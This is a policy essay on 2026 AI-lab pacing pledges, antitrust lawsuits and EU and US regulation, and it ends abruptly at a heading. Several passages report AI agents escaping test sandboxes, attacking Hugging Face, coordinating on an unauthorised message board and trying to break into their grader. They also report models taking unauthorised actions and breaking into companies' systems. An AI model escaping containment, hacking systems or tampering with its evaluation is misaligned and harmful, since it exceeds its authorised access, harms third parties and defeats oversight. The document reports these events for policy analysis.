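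## The AI companies' 2026 pledges to slow down

A frontier developer can postpone its next model wherever the computers are, whereas a town can only keep a data centre off its own land. In March 2026 the campaign StopTheRace demanded that the developers pause together. By December the heads of four rival companies had publicly endorsed slowing down, but not pausing, and much of what they endorsed depended on what others did.

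### Anthropic's change of policy in February

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate safety measures, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). The pledge had appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must have in place as its models become more capable. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the new policy, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

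This is the replacement argument, made by a company that could itself have paused. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry must do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change left only statements of intent. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its commitments, but he thought they had improved safety because the company treated breaking them as a serious matter.

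### A summer of incidents

In July, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them. Most were running on an unreleased research model. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

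OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and stopped work on its next Astra model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions in tests. Anthropic moved staff to security work, and they couldn't return to their old jobs until their teams had met security criteria. Fortune (2026) describes new controls at both companies. OpenAI's monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

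These pauses were unilateral, but they were repairs, and each company could resume once it was satisfied with its own fix.

Meanwhile, about 1,337 employees of the main Western developers, including chief scientists and co-founders, signed a broader appeal asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. On 8 September Jacob Coxon left the field, giving the warning that Marcus used to argue for a boycott. Four days later the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown.

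### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that he feared more capable models might repeat the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

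He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He now thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend.

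His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately and unconditionally committed to giving evaluators this access. The limits on pace depended on other companies and, in part, on help from governments.

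He also thought there was a limit to how far democracies could slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that if they slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, those developers would pull ahead. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The year or two he wanted is therefore longer than he thought democracies could safely delay alone, unless they lengthened their lead or China slowed down too.

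### What the other companies promised

Berkowitz reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

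Altman made the most specific promise, saying that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work. Musk soon qualified his support. He wrote that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Withholding capabilities might prevent some misuse, but it would not address models that escape from tests, as OpenAI's did in July, or models that help build their successors inside the company.

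| Company | What it promised | Condition | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access for outside evaluators | None | The evaluators, who may publish |
| Anthropic | A delay of at least six weeks to its next model | Longer if its own progress disappoints | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI | The same access for evaluators | None stated | The evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Support for the direction of the plan | Details to be settled | Nobody named |
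| SpaceXAI | Support, with research unlikely to slow | None stated | Nobody named |

The companies had good reason to be vague. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic saw the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. A public endorsement provides very little assurance, because a company can easily make one and go on racing. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they were trying to achieve regulatory capture or influence the election.

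On 29 September leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check its safety work, and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word accord names no auditors, deadlines or penalties, and argues that the signatories already had such controls. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, though neither had joined the September endorsements. Because the accord covers only supervision, a company could comply fully while developing models as fast as before.

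### OpenAI's autumn pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. Although it began eight days after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, it was not a concession to rivals or the start of a joint slowdown, and OpenAI resumed work without asking anything of other companies.

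On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among events since July, along with hacks by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google.

Incidents therefore caused more measurable pausing in 2026 than the pledges did, at least until November. A company that has just lost control of a model has its own reasons to stop, apart from any promise to competitors. But incidents can't produce a lasting slowdown if each company stops at a different time and restarts as soon as it has fixed its own problem.

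### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to the essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy.

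Unlike the earlier pauses, the delay was not prompted by any incident or suspected incident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, were now making the same move. These transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, because a company can make up for a late start by adding computers, but senior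 researchers who spend a year on security are not improving the next model.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei described this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

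The 14-day wait is a very small step. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the company loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model made research 20% faster, the company would lose 14 × 0.2, or 2.8 days of work at the old speed. If it doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 14 days. The rule therefore delays research more as self-improvement becomes more powerful, but even then it postpones each speedup by only two weeks.

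In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that developers can build it safely. Most of the essay proposes a federal law that would bind every developer.

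Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A single day's trading is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price. Still, shares in AI suppliers had fallen in September when the same man called for the whole industry to slow down. Investors may have feared one company's delay less than a general slowdown, which would reduce spending on chips.

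### How fast Anthropic was moving

The best measurement of Anthropic's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

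METR's estimate is for tasks with a clear goal, on which AI training works particularly well, and is weaker evidence of how fast models are improving at tasks with vaguer goals. Outsiders will also find the estimate difficult to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

The finding is somewhat at odds with the September essay, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise. Amodei had not yet promised to delay anything, and METR was examining the company before pretraining would have begun. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, but both companies must have begun work on these models well before the pledges could have changed much. How soon they release the next generation will be a fairer test of the pledges.

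METR's estimate helps show how much a six-week delay matters. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast, an advance that used to take a year takes six months. Adding six weeks makes it about seven and a half months, still much faster than before. Returning to the old speed would require a six-month delay for every such advance. Six weeks is therefore small compared with the acceleration that worries Amodei, though he can fairly call it substantial relative to his company's lead over its rivals.

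Google was meanwhile advertising its rapid progress. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Hassabis had endorsed pacing in September but had not promised to avoid self-improvement.

### Who could check

Amodei called the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's evaluators had started work by November. They get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, and they can examine the training process as well as the finished model.

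Evaluators have received less access than the original promise implied. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, because they have intellectual property to protect. Protecting it is a real difficulty when evaluators might visit several rivals, but withholding information leaves each company to decide which of its own secrets are relevant to safety.

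A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised the more basic doubt that the delay might be a normal gap between projects. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that an insider would expose such a blatant deception. An evaluator could settle the matter if Anthropic shared its computing records and the plans it had made for November before it decided to wait.

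Without such access, the public depends on companies to disclose what they have done. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it and six days after Hassabis endorsed Amodei's plan.

Checking whether companies keep their pledges matters to rivals as well as to the public, because secrecy makes it harder for a company to slow down on the condition that others do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If evaluators published how fast each company was advancing, that could make it easier for the others to hold back, but it could also expose the companies to legal trouble.

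### Why an agreement may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It is best known for preventing competitors from fixing prices, but competitors can also harm customers by agreeing to produce less or to stop improving their products. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

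A company can delay its own model for any length of time without breaking Section 1, as long as it acts without an agreement with anyone else. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that each would wait six weeks, each would take less commercial risk, but their legal position would be much weaker. Antitrust law therefore makes unilateral restraint the easiest option for developers, although the payoff table suggests they will like it least.

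Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too harmful to allow, and held that this was for Congress to decide.

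Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

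Antitrust officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head offered to meet any company with a specific concern.

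Kanter's answer is stronger for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws an analogy with a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the authorities said that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to breach antitrust law. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably tell Anthropic how its agents escaped from their test environment. But the statement did not cover agreements about how fast to develop products or when to release them, which a slowdown would require.

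Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. A favourable answer would reduce the risk of a government lawsuit, but customers could still sue. Existing laws that shelter joint research protect companies only partly, according to Holland & Knight. An American waiver wouldn't cover Europe, where, Constantin reports, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

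### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after the September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued in the federal court for Northern California on behalf of all U.S. subscribers to these services. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. They want the court to forbid the agreement and award them three times their losses.

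Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his written comment that some conversations would need a waiver as evidence that he understood the legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

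The plaintiffs argue that competitors have no right to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. They don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns, and their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if self-serving private agreements control its safety.

The companies could reply that endorsing an essay is not agreeing to do something. No public statement from September set a speed or a date, and Musk expected research to continue as before. The weeks of contact that Lehane described look more like coordination, but he did not mention SpaceXAI, and talks about safety may not have covered pace. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the four companies slowed down, and METR's finding makes that harder in Anthropic's case.

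SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its dispute to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The case was then still a proposed class action, and the court had not decided whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal.

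Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage restraint, because it acts like a fine for being careful. Suppose a slowdown made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5% less to its owner. Each subscriber would lose $12 a year, which the court would triple to $36. For 10 million subscribers, damages would total $360 million. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford this, but in the payoff table any penalty on careful developers makes rushing more attractive.

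The case also shows that developers can face a legal problem when they slow down together to avoid being replaced by rivals. If only Anthropic slowed down, a dissatisfied customer could switch to ChatGPT and wouldn't need to sue. A joint slowdown works because customers have no faster rival to switch to, but this also makes it look like a cartel. A law ordering every developer to slow down would avoid this problem because the companies would be following a government order rather than an agreement among themselves.

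### Whether one company should stop alone

Some people who fear advanced AI want a worried developer to stop without waiting for others, and to raise awareness by doing so. The blogger Scott Alexander argues against this strategy. Mowshowitz has replied to him, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a middle course, a limited pause that ends if others don't follow. They disagree largely about what rivals would do while that developer was stopped.

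RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the case against stopping with hypothetical numbers. In the example, Anthropic believes there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it develops advanced AI quickly itself, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. By that estimate, if Anthropic stops for good and a rival takes its place, the chance of a good outcome drops by 20 percentage points.

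Stopping might also persuade others to slow down, or a government to make them. Let *q* be the chance of that, and suppose that a general slowdown would raise the probability of a good outcome to 95% (an invented figure). Stopping for good is then the better choice if

95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) > 80,

which requires *q* to be above 57%. Few people would put the chance that high for a single company's protest. On these assumptions, stopping for good fails because replacement is so costly.

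A limited pause changes the second number. If nobody follows, the company starts work again, having lost some of its lead but not its place in the race. Suppose that this lowers the chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 78%. The pause is then worthwhile if

95*q* + 78(1 − *q*) > 80,

or if *q* is above about 12%. Irving's version can therefore make sense even if the company expects its rivals to ignore it.

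The result depends on how far the company falls behind before it restarts. American rivals are so close together that the leader could lose its position by pausing for several months. Customers and researchers who leave during the pause might not come back. If a failed pause reduced the chance of a good outcome to 70%, *q* would have to be above 40%. Irving's argument is therefore strongest for a short pause by a company with a comfortable lead.

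These figures also depend on the company being safer than whoever would replace it. If its rivals are just as careful, replacement does no harm, and even a small chance of persuading them justifies stopping. But every developer has a motive to think itself more careful than its rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI each believe that the 80% figure applies to them and the 60% figure to the other, both will keep going, although both would prefer the 95% they could get by slowing down together.

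Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei has earned such confidence. In his view, the November essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build advanced AI safely, or how the company would discover that it couldn't. He also questions the benefits of staying in the race. Amodei argues that a leading developer can start a "race to the top". When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its own safety standards are far too low.

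His objection weakens the replacement argument. If Anthropic's presence makes others hurry, its departure would remove some of that pressure, and rivals would not fill the whole gap. The race models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Gan partly support this. In both, the risk falls a little when one competitor leaves or slows down, but it remains large.

Competitors may also take longer to replace a company at the frontier than in the market for subscriptions. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up. Google's latest Gemini is a reason to doubt this. But if he is right, the two could slow the frontier together for a while without anyone else joining, and if only one stopped, the other would be its only close substitute.

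The disagreement about stopping alone doesn't settle what each side thinks of stopping together. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer a request from Alexander by saying whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Such a pause would remove only one of Amodei's three objections, the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead. The other two, his belief in the benefits of AI and in his company's ability to build it safely, would still apply. The November essay therefore gives no clear answer on the mutual pause that StopTheRace demanded in March.

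Some practices spread quickly from one company to another. OpenAI matched the promise of embedded evaluators in two and a half hours. That resembles the network model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, in which others copy a careful developer at the centre. But a company gives up far less by letting in evaluators than by delaying a model, so rivals had less to gain by refusing to copy the promise. By early December the six-week delay had been public for only a few days, too short a time to tell whether anyone would match it.

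Anthropic's delay also lacks the condition that makes Irving's proposal effective, because the delay doesn't depend on whether OpenAI and Google slow down. Amodei will end or extend it according to Anthropic's own progress on security and alignment. He could add the condition by announcing that Anthropic would wait until March if OpenAI and Google waited too, but the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* would probably call that another offer.

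## Laws that bind all developers in one market

Anthropic's delay does not bind other developers. If a law made every developer wait until March, none could use the time to overtake the others. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI also complains there that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

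Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. OpenAI's caution therefore depends partly on how cautious its rivals are. A law that bound those rivals would remove OpenAI's reason for using the exception.

### What the law has to contain

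Such a law has to place the same duty on every developer that could gain by neglecting it. It also needs a threshold, so that a two-person start-up doesn't face duties meant for Google. Legislators usually set the threshold by the amount of computing used in training or by revenue. A developer knows before it starts training whether it will exceed a computing threshold, but as methods improve, a dangerous model may need too little computing to reach it. A revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

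Inspectors have to check whether developers comply, because rivals can't see into each other's data centres. As in the race models, the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it also has to exceed what a developer gains by breaking the law.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has all these parts. Its rules for frontier developers cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

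Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the AI. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

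*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Act also covers foreign companies that offer their AI in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have the same duties in the European market as France's Mistral. A developer could avoid these duties by staying out of Europe, but it would lose its European customers.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to correct problems, have a model taken off the European market and impose fines. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

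A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta still has to obey the Act, so refusing to sign doesn't give it the advantage that a company gains by staying out of a purely voluntary pledge.

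### How much the largest fine would hurt

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the percentage applies to the whole corporate group's turnover in the preceding financial year.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by about 47% in that quarter and 144% in the one before. That implies roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for the year will be about $50 billion, and the largest fine the Commission could impose in 2027 would be

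0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion.

The maximum fine is more than twice the operating loss Anthropic reported for the third quarter. But it is only a thousandth of the company's value when it listed in November, which was $1.5 trillion according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. If breaking the rules helped Anthropic release the best model first, and this raised the company's value by more than 0.1%, its owners would profit even if the company were certain to pay the full fine. If the chance of paying were one in four, a gain of more than 0.025% would be enough. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 on 30 November. That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, about 175 times the maximum fine.

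Fast growth makes the fine smaller still relative to current revenue, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If Anthropic earned less in every quarter of 2025 than in the first quarter of 2026, its 2025 turnover was below $19 billion, and a fine imposed in December 2026 could not exceed about $570 million. For OpenAI, which expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, the maximum in 2027 would be roughly $1.05 billion. A rushed release worth $1 billion to OpenAI would be unprofitable only if the Commission always caught such releases and imposed the maximum, and even then the loss would be only about $50 million.

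The power to take a model off the market is a stronger deterrent than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU (an invented share), losing those sales for a year would cost it $10 billion, almost seven times the maximum fine. But removing Claude would also hurt European businesses that rely on it, which might make the Commission reluctant to use this power.

### Enforcement from August to December

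The Commission has few people to detect violations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model-evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. If regulators depend on companies to report their own failures, heavy fines may deter companies from reporting as much as from being careless.

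The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. In others, the office asked more than 30 companies that had not published adequate training-data summaries to explain how they were complying.

On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information after the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office had found them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since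 changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not yet penalised either company.

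Four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a new kind of offence, and the Commission moved quickly from requests to planned proceedings. But after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Like the regulators in the model by Alalawi and colleagues, the Commission may stop enforcing if a trade dispute makes enforcement too costly. Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission in July to use its powers early, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

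### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The AI Act exempts some research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption matters here because OpenAI's agents ran mostly on an unreleased research model. Claude's attacks also happened during a test, after Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly gave Claude real internet access.

Some lawyers argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing. But the official says the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

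On the lawyers' reading, the Commission could do nothing about a model that a developer keeps for its own research, however dangerous the model is. On the official's reading, whether a developer breaks the law depends partly on luck. Two developers could run the same careless test, and only the one whose model escaped into Europe would have broken the law. A developer confident in its containment would have little reason to take more care.

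Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader approach, which would treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The reading would also suit the present race better, because developers increasingly use their newest models internally to build the next ones. A rule that begins only at release may leave out the months of greatest danger. If the Commission goes ahead, a court may have to decide whether the broader reading is correct.

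### Speed and the manner of training

The Act governs how developers train and release models, but not how fast. It doesn't limit how much computing power they use or how many models they release in a year, and it doesn't stop them from using one model to help build the next. Risk assessments take time, but a company can hire more people and do much of the work while training continues.

Even an order to take a model off the European market would not stop its developer from using it for research in California. The developer would lose sales but keep the model's help with research, which METR thinks is responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration.

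In Gan's model, requiring every company to reserve some of its computing for safety reduced the risk much less than a common limit on pace did. The AI Act resembles that requirement more than it resembles a limit on pace. It can still make developers more careful, which was its purpose, but slowing frontier AI would require a different law.

### California and New York

American states have passed weaker laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

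New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original. The law takes effect in January 2027.

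In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Fines of this size can't deter a frontier developer by themselves, so the laws depend mainly on publicity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that transparency laws like SB 53 and RAISE suited a time when nobody knew exactly which risks would appear or how to test for them, and that governments could later use the information developers disclosed to write stricter laws. By June 2026 he thought it was time for those stricter laws.

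Disclosure requirements also have limits. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that a company can submit one document for the law and have another that it takes seriously. He doubts that anyone can specify a risk report in enough detail to stop a company from gaming it.

### The fight over overriding state law

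Congress could replace such state laws with a national one, a step called pre-emption. Supporters want to spare companies from following 50 different sets of rules. Opponents fear that Congress will remove the states' protections and put little in their place, a fear the earliest attempts justified. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

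The third attempt offered more in exchange. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to report serious incidents and submit to outside audits twice a year. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours.

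Obernolte and Trahan then split it into 11 bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, appeared on 23 July. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse, describes its tiers. Large developers would publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed private verifier to judge whether the plan is adequate, including for models used only inside the company. Covering those models would avoid the gap that the research exemption may leave in Europe. The bill would also allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent.

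By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Large Democratic gains in the midterm elections then made safety legislation more likely, according to *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, wants the government itself to review the most advanced models because he considers private audits insufficient.

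A federal law can keep competition between developers fair without overriding state law. If Congress sets a minimum and California goes further, every developer that does business in California faces the same additional duty. Conflicting rules could still waste money, which is a reason to coordinate paperwork and definitions but not to stop states from demanding more care.

Anthropic has moved towards this view. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted pre-emption if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised revisions to address pre-emption. By 30 November, Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

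### What Amodei asked Congress for

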